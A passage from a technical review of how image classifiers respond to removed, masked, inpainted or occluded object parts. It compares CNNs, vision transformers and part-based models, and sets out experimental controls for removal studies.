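| With grey areas | Grey | 25.4% | 35.6% | 16.2% |
| With grey areas | Layer masking | 37.8% | 44.3% | 22.5% |

In the first row, blacking out random patches changed more predictions than blacking out the most important ones, so the row makes no sense as a measure of lost content. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that the most important patches usually lie next to each other and form one black blob, whereas random ones form a crossword-like pattern. With layer masking, losing the most important patches is worse than losing random ones, as expected.

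The shape of a masked region can also reveal what it hides. Blacking out a pair of sunglasses along their outline leaves a black shape that looks like sunglasses. To measure this effect, the researchers masked the labelled object and recorded the accuracy, then cut the mask into quarters, moved each to the opposite corner and measured again. The rearranged mask has the same area and colour but no informative outline.

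For classes such as sunglasses and obelisks, accuracy with the intact black or grey mask was surprisingly close to accuracy with the broken one, which partly uncovers the object. The mask colours added to the problem, because sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey. An experimenter could wrongly conclude that the network recognises sunglasses from the face around them. Black filler can also cause the opposite error. The network often mistook the prairie grouse for the black grouse, which makes it look more dependent on seeing the bird than it is. On average, layer masking gave the lowest accuracy with intact masks and the highest with broken ones, so it depended least on the outline.

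### Training on images with holes

Another remedy is RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2018. It trains new copies of the network on images with pixels blacked out, so that blacked-out test images resemble the training data. Jain and colleagues adapted it to patches and retrained both of their networks with half of the patches missing. The retrained ResNet changed its predictions far less often than the original, and LIME's rankings on it became clearly better than random ones. The ViT with deleted tokens behaved almost the same before and after retraining, so Jain and colleagues argue that a ViT doesn't need retraining.

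Retraining takes a lot of compute and, more seriously, produces a different network. Training a ResNet on half-empty images strongly encourages it to rely on many cues, since any one of them may be missing. The retrained network might therefore still predict "ballplayer" without the glove when the original would not. This may be tolerable if the goal is only to rank the regions of an image, but it could change the answer to how the original network responds to missing parts.

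Many recent CNNs have already had some of this training, because common augmentation methods, which randomly alter training images, fill parts of them with grey. The lower half of the table shows how much difference this training makes. But the training doesn't stop the network from using the outline of a hole. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that the augmented ResNet-50 still did so for sunglasses and megaliths.

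### Where the transformers' advantage comes from

The best-known comparison of the two designs, *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021), came before these remedies. The team blacked out patches in all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and averaged the accuracy over five random selections. With half of the patches black, ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 0.1%, equal to guessing among 1,000 labels, while DeiT-S, a ViT of about the same size, still had 70%. DeiT-B, a larger version, had 37% with 90% of the patches black. The transformers were also more accurate when the team chose the patches from the foreground or the background instead of at random.

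An accuracy of 0.1% with half of the photograph still visible reflects the effect of black squares more than the loss of content. In another experiment that makes this clearer, Naseer and colleagues shrank each image to 128 by 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black square of 224 by 224. The whole scene remained, though smaller and coarser. DeiT-S classified 62.9% of these images correctly and ResNet-50 only 5.4%.

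As with the ballplayer, the fact that DeiT keeps the label is not evidence that it recognises objects as wholes. Removing half of the patches at random hardly changes the average evidence per patch, so BagNet would also keep most of its labels if it could leave out the empty patches.

DeiT-S and ResNet-50 both received black squares, so the removal method doesn't explain the gap between them, but training might. Naseer and colleagues note that the DeiT models were trained with extensive augmentation, and list their ResNet-50 among the networks trained without it. In *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022) object that such comparisons used CNNs with outdated designs and training. They compared newer CNNs, called ConvNeXt, with Swin transformers of the same size and similar accuracy. The two performed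 about equally well when another object partly hid the target in simulated scenes, although Swin did better when much of the target was hidden.

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) blacked out squares in 5,000 ImageNet images that nearly all of these networks classified correctly when intact. The table shows the networks' accuracy with half of each image blacked out.

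| Network | Design | Intact | Half black, 16-pixel squares | Half black, 8-pixel squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 96.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| ConvNeXt-S | CNN | 97.8% | 74.4% | 37.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B | CNN | 97.8% | 88.8% | 58.1% |
| ViT-S | transformer | 96.1% | 85.1% | 25.9% |
| ViT-B | transformer | 97.5% | 89.2% | 40.0% |
| Swin-B | transformer | 97.6% | 93.3% | 88.4% |

ConvNeXt-B, a CNN, almost matches ViT-B when the blacked-out squares are 16 pixels wide and is well ahead when they are 8 pixels wide, probably because of how ViT-B divides the image into patches. Each 16-pixel square lines up with a single ViT patch, so half of the patches stay intact. With 8-pixel squares, a patch stays intact only if all four of its quarters do, which happens about one time in sixteen. Swin starts from patches of 4 by 4 pixels, so about half of them are intact in both tests, and Swin-B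 loses only five points.

Naseer and colleagues had partly anticipated this by repeating their test with the black squares shifted off the grid and with single black pixels. The transformers still did better than ResNet-50, but the accuracy of ViT-L, the largest, fell sharply when the squares were off the grid.

Architecture, training and removal method all affect how a network responds to missing patches. Jain and colleagues trained their ResNet and ViT with the same simple augmentation, random crops and mirror images. When they painted patches black for both, the ViT had much less bias, and deleting its tokens reduced the bias further. So something about the ViT helps even without heavy augmentation, although the two networks' training also differed in other settings. Balasubramanian and Feizi's ResNet-50 averaged 18.1% accuracy with random black patches. Training with augmentation raised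 this to 65.1%, and layer masking raised it to 57.7% without retraining. The architecture was the same each time, so convolution does not make ResNet-50's collapse inevitable. Even with layer masking, though, ResNets were still less accurate than transformers.

Training also affects the results, both within a design and in comparisons between designs. *PatchDropout* (2022) reports that ViTs trained with randomly deleted tokens lose less accuracy when information is missing. *MixPro* (2023) found that a DeiT-S was more robust at every level of patch removal when trained with a different augmentation method. In *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing* (2023), ConvNeXt networks trained on images containing patches from other images did better than ordinary ConvNeXt networks and, with large patches, better than ordinary Swin networks of the same size class.

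Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled how much architecture, training and removal method each contribute, and no study from these years seems to have varied the three separately in one experiment. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) found an advantage for transformers, but also a clear difference between two models with the same architecture and input size, which it attributes mainly to stronger augmentation and better training data. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows masked images that ViTs classify correctly and a ResNet-50 does not. But it deleted tokens for the ViTs and had to fill the holes for the ResNet, so the comparison does not separate the effect of architecture from that of the removal method. *OASIC* (2026) attributes the robustness of transformers largely to self-supervised pretraining,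 which is training on images without labels, but does not test this. Such pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because the DeiT models and the ViT-S of Jain and colleagues learned from labelled images and were also robust.

### Controls for a removal experiment

These results suggest several checks for an experiment that removes part of an object and reports what happened to the label.

- Remove a region of the same size and shape elsewhere in the same image. If blacking out a wheel lowers the score for "bicycle" by 3 and blacking out an equal area of road lowers it by 2, the wheel itself accounts for only about 1. If the part consists of scattered pieces, the comparison region should be scattered as well.
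- Use several fillers, including one whose colour is unlike both the object and its close alternatives. A result that holds only for black may come from a case like the prairie grouse. With a ViT the experimenter can also delete tokens, and with a CNN use layer masking.
- Break up the outline. Swapping the quarters of the mask, as Balasubramanian and Feizi did, shows whether the shape of the hole gives the object away.
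- For a ViT, place the holes both on and off the patch grid, and vary their size.
- Look at the new labels as well as counting flips. A dog that becomes another breed has probably lost some evidence, while one that becomes a crossword puzzle has met a filler that looks like something else.
- Compare blanking with inpainting, which the experiments on named parts often use. Inpainting avoids the unnatural patch, but a generator may put back what the experimenter took out. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a dog's snout, which is the most likely thing to belong in a snout-shaped gap on a dog's face. Someone therefore has to look at the filled images and check that the part is really gone. If the label changes under blanking but not under a successful inpainting, the filler is the likely cause.

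## Adding and removing named parts one at a time

A square patch may cover half of a dog's ear and some of the grass behind it, so researchers need to know exactly where the ear is to test whether a classifier relies on the ear. In several datasets of photographs, people have outlined and named the parts of each object. Researchers can use these outlines to start with a single part and add the others, or to remove parts from the complete object.

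### Rebuilding objects on a black canvas

Sarvadevabhatla, Venkatraman and Babu (2016), in *‘Part’ly first among equals*, added parts one at a time until the object was complete. Their benchmark, PPSS-12, turns each of 1,850 cropped photographs of objects in 12 categories, such as buses, cats and bicycles, into a sequence of images. The first image usually shows only one part, and each later image adds another in its proper place.

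The team added and removed parts in orders based on human eye movements. Using an earlier dataset of where people looked in some of the same photographs, they counted how often people looked at each part and ranked the parts of each category. Large parts attract more looks just because they are large, so the team also ranked the parts by looks per unit of area. Two further rankings gave early looks more weight. The results are averages over the four orders.

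The team's measure, the Contextual Dissimilarity Score, is low if a classifier gets close to the right label early in the sequence. For each image, they used WordNet to compute the similarity between the predicted and true labels, from 0 to 1. Exact matching would have been awkward, because ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog but no plain "dog". In a sequence of N images, image j gets the weight (N − j + 1) / N, so the first image counts most. The score is one minus the weighted mean of the similarities.

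Suppose a sequence has four images, with similarities of 0.2, 0.6, 1 and 1. The weights are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, which add up to 2.5. The weighted sum is 0.2 + 0.45 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.4, the weighted mean is 1.4 / 2.5 = 0.56, and the score is 0.44. A network whose labels were never right, but always had a similarity of 0.56, would also score 0.44. So we can't tell from the score which part made the difference, or whether the label was ever exactly right.

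The team tested four CNNs trained on ImageNet. In one version of the test, the parts appear on a black canvas. In another, the photograph around the object stays visible, and the parts appear inside a black box where the object was. Two more versions start with a blurred photograph and bring the parts into focus one at a time.

| Network | Error rate on complete objects | Score, black canvas | Score, with surroundings | Score, strong blur | Score, weaker blur |
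|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 24% | 0.5264 | 0.4319 | 0.4544 | 0.3490 |
| VGG-19 | 25% | 0.4136 | 0.4147 | 0.3628 | 0.2880 |
| NiN | 32% | 0.4788 | 0.4492 | 0.4689 | 0.3882 |
| AlexNet | 35% | 0.4499 | 0.4470 | 0.4450 | 0.3803 |

GoogLeNet and VGG-19 were almost equally accurate on complete objects, but GoogLeNet had the worst score of all on the black canvas and VGG-19 had the best. GoogLeNet may need more of an object's parts, or it may just be less accurate on images that are mostly black. Because of missingness bias, the score mixes these two effects. When a cat's head is shown on a black canvas, the rest of the cat is missing and most of the image is black.

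The same problem affects the comparison between the two versions with black filler. GoogLeNet's score improved by 18% when the surroundings were visible, and Sarvadevabhatla and colleagues suggest that its architecture is good at using context. However, the surroundings also replace much of the black, which could help even a network that doesn't use context. VGG-19's score hardly changed. The surroundings may not have helped it, or a black box in the middle of a street scene may have lowered its score as much as the street raised it.

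The blurred versions avoid the black filler, but they don't remove any parts. Even the first image shows the whole object, though indistinctly, so a good score may reflect tolerance of blur.

The team also ran a study with people, which they call rudimentary. The median human score was at most 0.20 in any version of the test. In the easiest version it was 0, meaning that people named the category from the first image. People did far better than any of the networks, though part of their advantage may come from not being confused by black canvases.

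PPSS-12 can't separate the two hypotheses about how classifiers work, because every part appears in its proper place. A model that adds up cues and a model that relies on configuration should both improve as the object fills in. The order is also a problem, because the parts people look at first may not be the ones a network relies on. For example, a network that recognises cats by their fur would do badly on a sequence that starts with the eyes.

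### Erasing parts into the background

Badisa and Channappayya (2024), in *Inpainting the Gaps*, instead erased parts from complete objects. They used PartImageNet, which, according to *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues, 2023), has 24,095 ImageNet photographs from 158 categories, with two to five parts outlined per object. A four-legged animal, for example, can have a head, a body, feet and a tail. They erased parts singly and in combination, making up to 32 edited versions of each photograph, and filled the gaps with an inpainting program.

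They compared six such programs and found that two, LaMa and ZITS, painted the missing parts back in. As with the dog's snout that Balasubramanian and Feizi describe, an experimenter who didn't look at the edited images could see that the label hadn't changed and conclude that the part doesn't matter. A program that is very good at restoring photographs can therefore be the wrong choice for this purpose.

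Badisa and Channappayya chose MI-GAN partly because it filled the gaps with background. They also say it produces plausible images, needs little computing power and has a better FID, a standard measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones. But they don't report how often MI-GAN restored a part or left a visible smudge. Unlike black filler, background filler doesn't leave the outline of the part behind.

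They were evaluating explanation methods, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a vision transformer's prediction. For each method, they added up the estimates for the pixels in each part, then removed the parts that the method ranked lowest or highest. With all but one of the methods, removing the lowest-ranked parts left the predicted label unchanged in about 99% of images, and removing the highest-ranked parts changed it in 76% to 84%.

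Some parts therefore matter much more than others, but the paper doesn't report which. It gives results for each explanation method and model, but not for individual parts such as heads, feet or tails. The team must have had the relevant numbers, because another of their tests compares each method's ranking of the parts with the actual drop in score when each part is removed alone. They published only how well the two agree, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. The best result was 86, for a transformer pretrained with the DINO method, which corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.73. The best result for the largest transformer was 70, a correlation of 0.40. These correlations are rough, since an object with two parts can only give 1 or −1.

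The large contrast between high-ranked and low-ranked parts may also be partly due to their size. Adding up estimates over pixels favours large parts, and erasing an animal's body leaves very little of the animal. In another test, the team ranked the parts by their average importance per pixel, removed them in order and averaged the accuracy over all stages. The order still made a difference, but a much smaller one. With one of the better explanation methods, the DINO model's average accuracy was 19.9% when the most important parts were removed first and 27.7% when the least important were removed first. For a standard ViT-Base, the figures were 23.5% and 26.0%.

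ViT-Base gave higher scores when the gaps were inpainted than when they were blanked out, but the filler made little difference for DINO and for MAE, another pretraining method. Both methods train on incomplete views of images, which Badisa and Channappayya think makes the models less dependent on the whole object. This fits the earlier evidence that training with missing regions changes how a model responds to them.

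### Birds rendered without a part

FunnyBirds, a dataset that Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth published in 2023, uses synthetic birds, so a program can render the same bird with or without a chosen part and no inpainting is needed. Badisa and Channappayya explain that the training images include birds with parts missing. If removing the beak lowers the score of a model trained on FunnyBirds, the drop should therefore reflect the loss of the beak rather than an unfamiliar kind of image.

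However, the model has to be trained on these images, so FunnyBirds can't be used to test how an existing ImageNet classifier handles a missing part. Training on incomplete birds also encourages a model to rely on many cues, as retraining on images with holes does. FunnyBirds works well for its intended purpose, checking whether an explanation method correctly identifies the important parts, but it is less useful for predicting how a classifier will respond when a part is missing from a photograph of a real bird.

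### Blurring pieces of aircraft

Unlike the experiments above, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) compares the loss of a part with the loss of an equally large region elsewhere. The classifier was a small ConvNeXt trained to sort cropped photographs of aircraft into 70 families, such as Boeing 737 or Dash 8. It was correct on 92.2% of the test photographs.

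The photographs had no outlines marking the parts, so Sharma looked for parts in the network's internal activity. The last stage of the network divides the image into a grid of 7 by 7 cells and represents each cell with 768 numbers. Sharma trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites these numbers as a combination of a few features out of 8,192. For each of the most active features, Sharma inspected the 50 cells that activated it most strongly, and picked eight features that seemed to match something recognisable, such as landing gear or cabin windows.

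Blurring only the cell that activated a feature changed the label in 1.5% of cases, compared with 0.5% for a random cell. Blurring a 3-by-3 block of cells changed it in 22.0% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a random block. The results varied a lot between features.

| What the feature mostly responds to | Labels changed, target block | Labels changed, random block | Drop in score, target block |
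|---|---|---|---|
| Flap track fairings (housings under the wing) | 54% | 6% | 5.8 |
| Cockpits of old warplanes | 38% | 10% | 4.8 |
| Landing gear struts and nearby areas, Dash 8 | 24% | 2% | 5.6 |
| Wing areas near the engines, Boeing 747 | 22% | 2% | 4.6 |
| Windows of business jets | 16% | 6% | 4.2 |
| Windows of airliners | 12% | 6% | 3.9 |
| Struts between the wings of biplanes | 6% | 2% | 2.7 |
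| Rear landing gear, Boeing 737 | 4% | 2% | 4.3 |

The flip rate can mislead, as the last row shows. Blurring the landing gear of a Boeing 737 lowered the correct label's score almost as much as blurring a warplane's cockpit, but changed the label about a tenth as often, presumably because the correct label started further ahead of the next-highest one. Each row also covers only 50 images, so the difference between 4% and 2% is one image.

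The random blocks are a useful but imperfect control. They could fall on sky or runway, so the comparison partly measures the difference between the aircraft and its background. They were also smaller on average, because Sharma cut off any part of a block that extended beyond the image. A block centred on a randomly chosen cell covers a mean of about 7.4 cells instead of nine. A stricter control would blur an equal area elsewhere on the same aircraft.

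The features don't correspond neatly to parts either. The one for flap track fairings also responds to areas of the fuselage, and a 3 by 3 block covers up to 18% of the image, far more than a fairing does. Sharma picked the features by hand and tested each on the images that activated it most, so 22% is not an estimate for aircraft parts in general.

Sharma then set the features to zero inside the network without changing the photographs. Even removing a feature from all 49 cells lowered the correct label's score by an average of only 0.098 and changed no labels. So the blurred blocks contained much more evidence than the one feature used to find them.

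The effects of blurring also don't add up cell by cell. Blurring the target cell alone lowered the correct label's score by 0.48 on average, while blurring the block lowered it by 4.50. That is more than nine times as much, even though the block has at most nine cells and the target cell was the one that activated the feature most. A model that adds up separate evidence from each cell would probably not behave like this. But, as with Brendel and Bethge's test, this doesn't show that the network uses configuration. An engine that spans four cells may still be recognisable when one is blurred but not when all four are.

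### Classifiers trained on part labels

All these classifiers learned only from the label of the whole image. Teaching a classifier the parts explicitly should make it easier to see how it uses them. Sitawarin and colleagues built such a classifier in two stages. First, a segmentation network estimates how likely each pixel is to belong to each part, such as a bird's head or a car's wheel, or to the background. Then a very small classifier receives only these part maps, not the photograph.

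In one version, the small classifier receives a coarse 4 by 4 summary of each part's map. In another, it receives five numbers for each part: a confidence, the two coordinates of its centre, and its approximate height and width. Both stages train together, with penalties for wrong part maps and wrong labels.

The purpose was to resist adversarial attacks, which change an image very slightly to produce a wrong label. These attacks could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The table compares a standard ResNet-50 with the five-number version, both trained with TRADES, a method that lets researchers give up some accuracy on unaltered images for more resistance to attack.

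| Photographs | Model | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PartImageNet, 11 broad classes | ResNet-50 | 90.6% | 7.7% |
| PartImageNet, 11 broad classes | Part-based | 90.8% | 24.1% |
| Cityscapes, people or vehicles | ResNet-50 | 96.7% | 52.5% |
| Cityscapes, people or vehicles | Part-based | 97.1% | 63.0% |
| PASCAL-Part, 5 classes | ResNet-50 | 80.2% | 12.6% |
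| PASCAL-Part, 5 classes | Part-based | 88.5% | 29.5% |

Most of the benefit seems to come from the part labels. With a different training method, the part-based model reached 86.5% accuracy on unattacked PartImageNet photographs, compared with 78.1% for the same design without part labels and 74.7% for ResNet-50. Accuracy under attack was similar for all three.

Sitawarin and colleagues also found that once the model had located the parts, their arrangement added almost nothing to its accuracy. This result is less prominent but matters more for the question of wholes and cues. The researchers varied how much spatial detail the small classifier received. When they averaged each part's map into a single number, which indicates roughly how much of that part the image contains but not where it is, accuracy was 83.9%. It was the same with the 4 by 4 summary, and a detailed 128 by 128 map raised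 it only to 84.3%. Accuracy under attack hardly changed either.

This is partly because the part names already indicate the kind of object. The model has separate maps for a bird's head and a four-legged animal's head, so anything it detects on the bird-head map is evidence for "bird". The segmentation network may well use the arrangement of the parts to decide which kind of head it is. But the second stage, which was meant to combine the parts into an object, could classify the object by adding up cues.

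Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*, built some of the arrangement of parts into their model, ROCK, which was inspired by Biederman's recognition-by-components. ROCK also starts with a segmentation network, but then checks the parts against rules about which ones should touch. For example, a bird's head and legs should touch its torso.

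To score a category, ROCK keeps the largest connected region it found for each part. For every rule that holds, it adds up the network's confidence over the pixels of the two parts. It then multiplies each sum by the rule's weight, which depends on how often the two parts touched in the training images, and adds the results. ROCK chooses the category with the highest total as the label.

Without special training against attacks, ROCK was about as accurate as ResNet-50 on unattacked photographs and more accurate on attacked ones. Under attacks that changed colour values by at most 1 in photographs from PASCAL-Part, ROCK's accuracy was 23.3% and ResNet-50's was 2.9%. Under attacks that changed them by at most 0.5 in photographs from 125 PartImageNet categories, ROCK's accuracy was 28.7% and ResNet-50's was 19.3%.

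The team also tested ROCK without its rules about how parts are arranged, so that it just added up its confidence in each category's parts. On PartImageNet, this version did better than full ROCK on unattacked photographs (69.8% against 66.7%) and worse under attack (27.9% against 31.3%). The pattern was the same on PASCAL-Part. The rules therefore helped when an attack had corrupted the part maps, and slightly hurt otherwise. The team suggests that they hurt because the segmentation network had trained without them.

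ROCK's resistance to attack may be overestimated because most attacks follow the gradient, which indicates how each pixel affects the score, and a rule that either holds or fails has no useful gradient. The ROCK team designed five attacks to get around this and also used attacks that need no gradient, and ROCK still did better than ordinary networks. But in *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), two of whom had worked on ROCK, still list the problem as a weakness.

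They also point out that earlier part-based models had only been tested on small datasets. PartImageNet++ contains 406,364 part outlines, covering 100 photographs in each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Choosing the parts was not always easy. The team took the parts of a hammer from the Wikidata database, added a ram's horns at the suggestion of volunteers, and left the flatworm as a single part.

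A segmentation network trained on these photographs then labelled the parts in the rest of ImageNet's training images. The team used all these labels to train MPM, an ordinary classifier with extra layers that predict the part maps during training. The team removes these layers afterwards, so the finished model takes no more computation than a normal one. When also trained on attacked images, MPM resisted attacks on the full ImageNet better than strong ordinary models did. An extended version of the paper, *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), repeats this claim and adds experiments on segmentation and on learning new categories from a few examples.

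Unlike the two-stage models, MPM can base its final label on anything in the image, not just the parts it has found. The part labels still influence what its internal layers represent.

### Surviving an attack and losing a part

Sitawarin and colleagues tested their models on attacks, noise and blur, swapped backgrounds and altered textures, but not on objects with missing parts. The main experiments on ROCK also cover attacks, image corruptions and textures, and the main results for MPM cover attacks, corruptions and unusual kinds of images.

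Resistance to attack is a poor substitute for testing a classifier on images with parts removed. An attack may change every pixel, but so slightly that a person can still see all the parts, while removing a leg completely changes some pixels and leaves most untouched. In the attacked images that Sitawarin and colleagues examined, the segmentation network often gave the parts the wrong names but still outlined them correctly, which it could not do for a missing leg.

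ROCK's scoring rule suggests what might happen when parts are missing. In an invented example, a bird's torso covers 200 cells of the model's coarse grid, its head 100, its wing 100 and its legs 50, and the network is fully confident about all of them. The rules have weights of 0.5 for head and torso, 0.3 for torso and legs, and 0.2 for torso and wing. The score for "bird" is then 0.5 × 300 + 0.3 × 250 + 0.2 × 300 = 285. Without the legs it is 210, which may well be enough to keep the label. Without the torso it is zero, even though the head is still visible, because every rule involves the torso. A person would still recognise the bird from its head, and so would a model that only adds up parts.

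By this reasoning, building the arrangement of parts into a model could make it more fragile when a central part is missing. Whether it does in practice depends on the segmentation network, which might label some of the wing as torso or fail to detect the head without a body next to it. A proper test could use the part outlines in PartImageNet, MI-GAN to erase the parts, and the public code for an ordinary ResNet-50 and for the part-based models of Sitawarin and colleagues.

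## Objects partly hidden behind other objects

When people see a dog behind a fence, they perceive its body as continuing behind the planks, because the fence is visible and its edges clearly belong to it. Psychologists call this amodal completion ("amodal" because the hidden part provides no sensory input). If an editor inpaints the legs away instead, nothing in the picture suggests that part of the dog is hidden.

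People recognize a partly hidden object more easily when they can see what is covering it. Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017) found this in *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion* by showing people some objects behind a black surface and others as fragments, with the rest of the object missing.

### Fragments seen for a fraction of a second

In their main experiment, Tang and colleagues used object fragments with no visible occluder, which are harder to recognize than objects behind one. They took 325 pictures of animals, chairs, faces, fruits and vehicles and made 40 versions of each, revealing different random pieces, which gave 13,000 images. Each image appeared for 25 to 150 milliseconds, and 21 people said which of the five categories it belonged to. They were right 80% of the time when about 35% of the object was visible and 59% of the time when only about 10% was,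 compared with the 20% expected from guessing. People also did well with fragments of invented shapes, so they don't need to have seen a particular kind of object partly hidden before.

People choosing from only five categories may be able to pick the right one from a patch of fur or the corner of an eye, so their accuracy alone doesn't show that they mentally completed the object.

On some trials, a noise pattern replaced the image as soon as it disappeared. This mask made whole objects harder to recognise only at the shortest exposures, but it severely impaired recognition of fragments at exposures of up to 100 milliseconds. The usual explanation is that a first wave of signals runs forward through the brain's visual areas within about 150 milliseconds and is enough to recognise a whole object. On this account, recognising fragments requires recurrent processing, in which signals also travel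 sideways and backwards, and the mask interrupts it.

Recordings from electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients fit this explanation. Responses to fragments came later than responses to whole objects, and the mask tended to impair recognition most for the images with the latest responses. That correlation was weak (0.37) and came from two electrodes that the team had selected for their strong responses.

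An ordinary CNN passes information only forward, from each layer to the next. Tang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features that AlexNet computes for whole objects, then tested it on the fragments. It was about as accurate as people on whole objects, but clearly less accurate than people when less than 40% of the object was visible. Four newer CNNs, including ResNet-50, were also less accurate than people on the fragments, and further training on the whole objects didn't help AlexNet.

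In AlexNet's features, fragments from different categories resembled each other more than they resembled the whole objects they came from. This looks a lot like missingness bias, so the loss of the parts themselves probably explains only some of the network's shortfall.

The team then connected each of the 4,096 units in one of AlexNet's last layers to all the others, forming a Hopfield network, which stores patterns and pulls damaged copies back towards them. For example, suppose the stored pattern is (1, 1, −1, −1) and a fragment produces (1, −1, −1, −1), with the second value wrong. In the simplest version, the network multiplies the two patterns position by position and adds up the results, which gives 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 2. It then multiplies the stored pattern by this sum, giving (2, 2, −2, −2), and limits every value to the range from −1 to 1, which restores the stored pattern. With many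 stored patterns, the network needs many rounds to settle.

The recurrent version classified 57% of the fragments correctly, a significant improvement on AlexNet alone, and its successes and failures became more like people's over the rounds. Its accuracy was 37% when it was fed the noise mask after two rounds and 58% when the mask came after 256. Tang and colleagues present this as a proof of principle and point out that a recurrent network with a fixed number of rounds is equivalent to a deeper feed-forward one, so the result doesn't rule out feed-forward networks that handle fragments well.

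Whether the Hopfield network helped also depended on the kind of occlusion. In *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the recurrent model. On images with plain masks, the Hopfield network raised accuracy from 40.9% to 46.8%, much as in the original study. But when the team pasted animals, furniture and other objects over photographs of vehicles, the network lowered accuracy from 48.6% to 46.0%. They suggest that a plain mask mostly silences some of the CNN's units, whereas a cat in front of a car also activates units for fur. The stored patterns may be of little use when the input contains strong evidence for something else. They also note that a Hopfield network can hold only a limited number of patterns, perhaps too few for these more varied photographs.

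### Real occlusion and newer classifiers

Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on real occlusion, rather than artificial images with pasted cats, in *Are deep learning models robust to partial object occlusion in visual recognition tasks?*, published in *Pattern Recognition*. According to the study's 2024 preprint, the team cropped about 88,000 images of single objects from video frames, covering 23 classes such as parrot, tiger and zebra. The videos came with ratings of whether each object was fully visible, up to half hidden, or more than half hidden. The team fine-tuned every model on unoccluded images only.

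Twenty people each labelled 200 images from a set of 552 by clicking through a tree of categories. The analysis excludes the two people who did worst compared with others who labelled the same images. The table shows accuracy on the 552 images.

| | Design | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin-B with Mixup | transformer | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
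| DeiT-B | transformer | 84.2% | 78.3% | 72.3% |
| ResNeXt-50 | CNN | 79.9% | 69.0% | 62.0% |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% |
| VGG-16 | CNN | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% |
| CompositionalNet | CNN built for occlusion | 67.9% | 54.3% | 44.0% |

The best model, a Swin transformer trained partly on blends of two images (Mixup), came within three points of human accuracy at every level of occlusion. Swin is a feed-forward network, so recurrence isn't necessary for near-human accuracy on occluded objects, at least when people have plenty of time and no visual mask interrupts their viewing.

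The exact size of the gap is uncertain because each level has only 184 images, so Swin's 77.2% has a margin of error of about six points. The comparison also slightly favours the models, because Kassaw and colleagues excluded small and blurry images and chose the cutoffs so that the top models would reach about 90% on unoccluded objects. On the full test set of about 26,000 images, the same Swin model was 89.4% accurate with nothing hidden and 59.7% accurate with more than half hidden.

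Kassaw and colleagues conclude that no model has a particular advantage under occlusion, because all lose accuracy at about the same rate. On the full test set, every model lost between 29 and 35 percentage points from the first occlusion level to the last. The models differed more in the share of their original accuracy that they kept under heavy occlusion, which was two thirds for the plain Swin model and less than half for CompositionalNet. A model's accuracy on unoccluded images predicted its rank on occluded ones well.

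The study appeared in 2026, but its newest network dates from 2021, so it doesn't cover the large models trained since then on far more images. The occluded images also show different objects from the unoccluded ones, often in crowded scenes, so factors other than the hidden parts may explain some of the lost accuracy.

### Which occluders do the most harm

Kassaw and colleagues tested whether artificial occlusion can stand in for real occlusion by covering parts of their unoccluded images with white, black, noisy or zebra-striped boxes, or with cut-out objects. The models' ranking stayed much the same, except that an ordinary ViT came last when black boxes covered up to half of the object. Its accuracy was then 36.7%, compared with 65.9% for objects behind real occluders.

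The accuracies were less comparable across types of occlusion. With more than half of the object hidden, the plain Swin model reached 59.4% on real occlusion, 69.8% with pasted objects and 78.5% with black boxes. Testing only with black boxes would therefore identify the best model but greatly overestimate its accuracy on real occlusion.

Under heavy occlusion, replacing black boxes with zebra-striped ones lowered DeiT's accuracy from 74.8% to 35.9% and ResNeXt-50's from 57.4% to 26.7%, but Swin's only from 78.5% to 76.2%. A likely reason for the large drops is that "zebra" is one of the 23 labels, so the stripes were a cue for a wrong answer.

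Classifiers were most clearly weaker than people when the occluder was diffuse, such as a fence or leaves, and left the object visible through many small gaps. Kassaw and colleagues measure diffuseness by finding the share of each occluding pixel's neighbours that are not part of the occluder, then averaging over all occluding pixels. They compared Swin with five people on about 250 images. When solid grey boxes hid most of the object, Swin did about as well as the people. When grids and slanting lines hid 70% to 90% of it, the gap between Swin and the people was about nine points wider than with the boxes.

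A second test, with another five people, used small squares as the occluders. Relative to people, Swin did much worse with squares up to 4 pixels wide than with squares of 8 or 16 pixels. The small squares probably contaminate nearly all of Swin's patches, as happened with ViTs when black squares didn't line up with the patch grid. Swin may therefore have trouble processing the visible pieces, a step that comes before joining them into an object.

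More recent models have a similar weakness. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* summarises accuracy across increasing amounts of occlusion in a single score. For the most accurate of four transformers trained on captioned images, this score was about 60% with simulated snow and 62% with rain, but between 77% and 81% with larger blacked-out areas. The other three models showed the same pattern, though the team ran each test only once.

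The occluder's texture also affects classification. In *OASIC*, vegetation and rubble in front of an object impaired classification more than smoke or plain grey did. The proposed method paints the occluder grey, then classifies the image with a model fine-tuned on images with grey areas. Grey patches apparently interfere less than leaves with a model trained this way.

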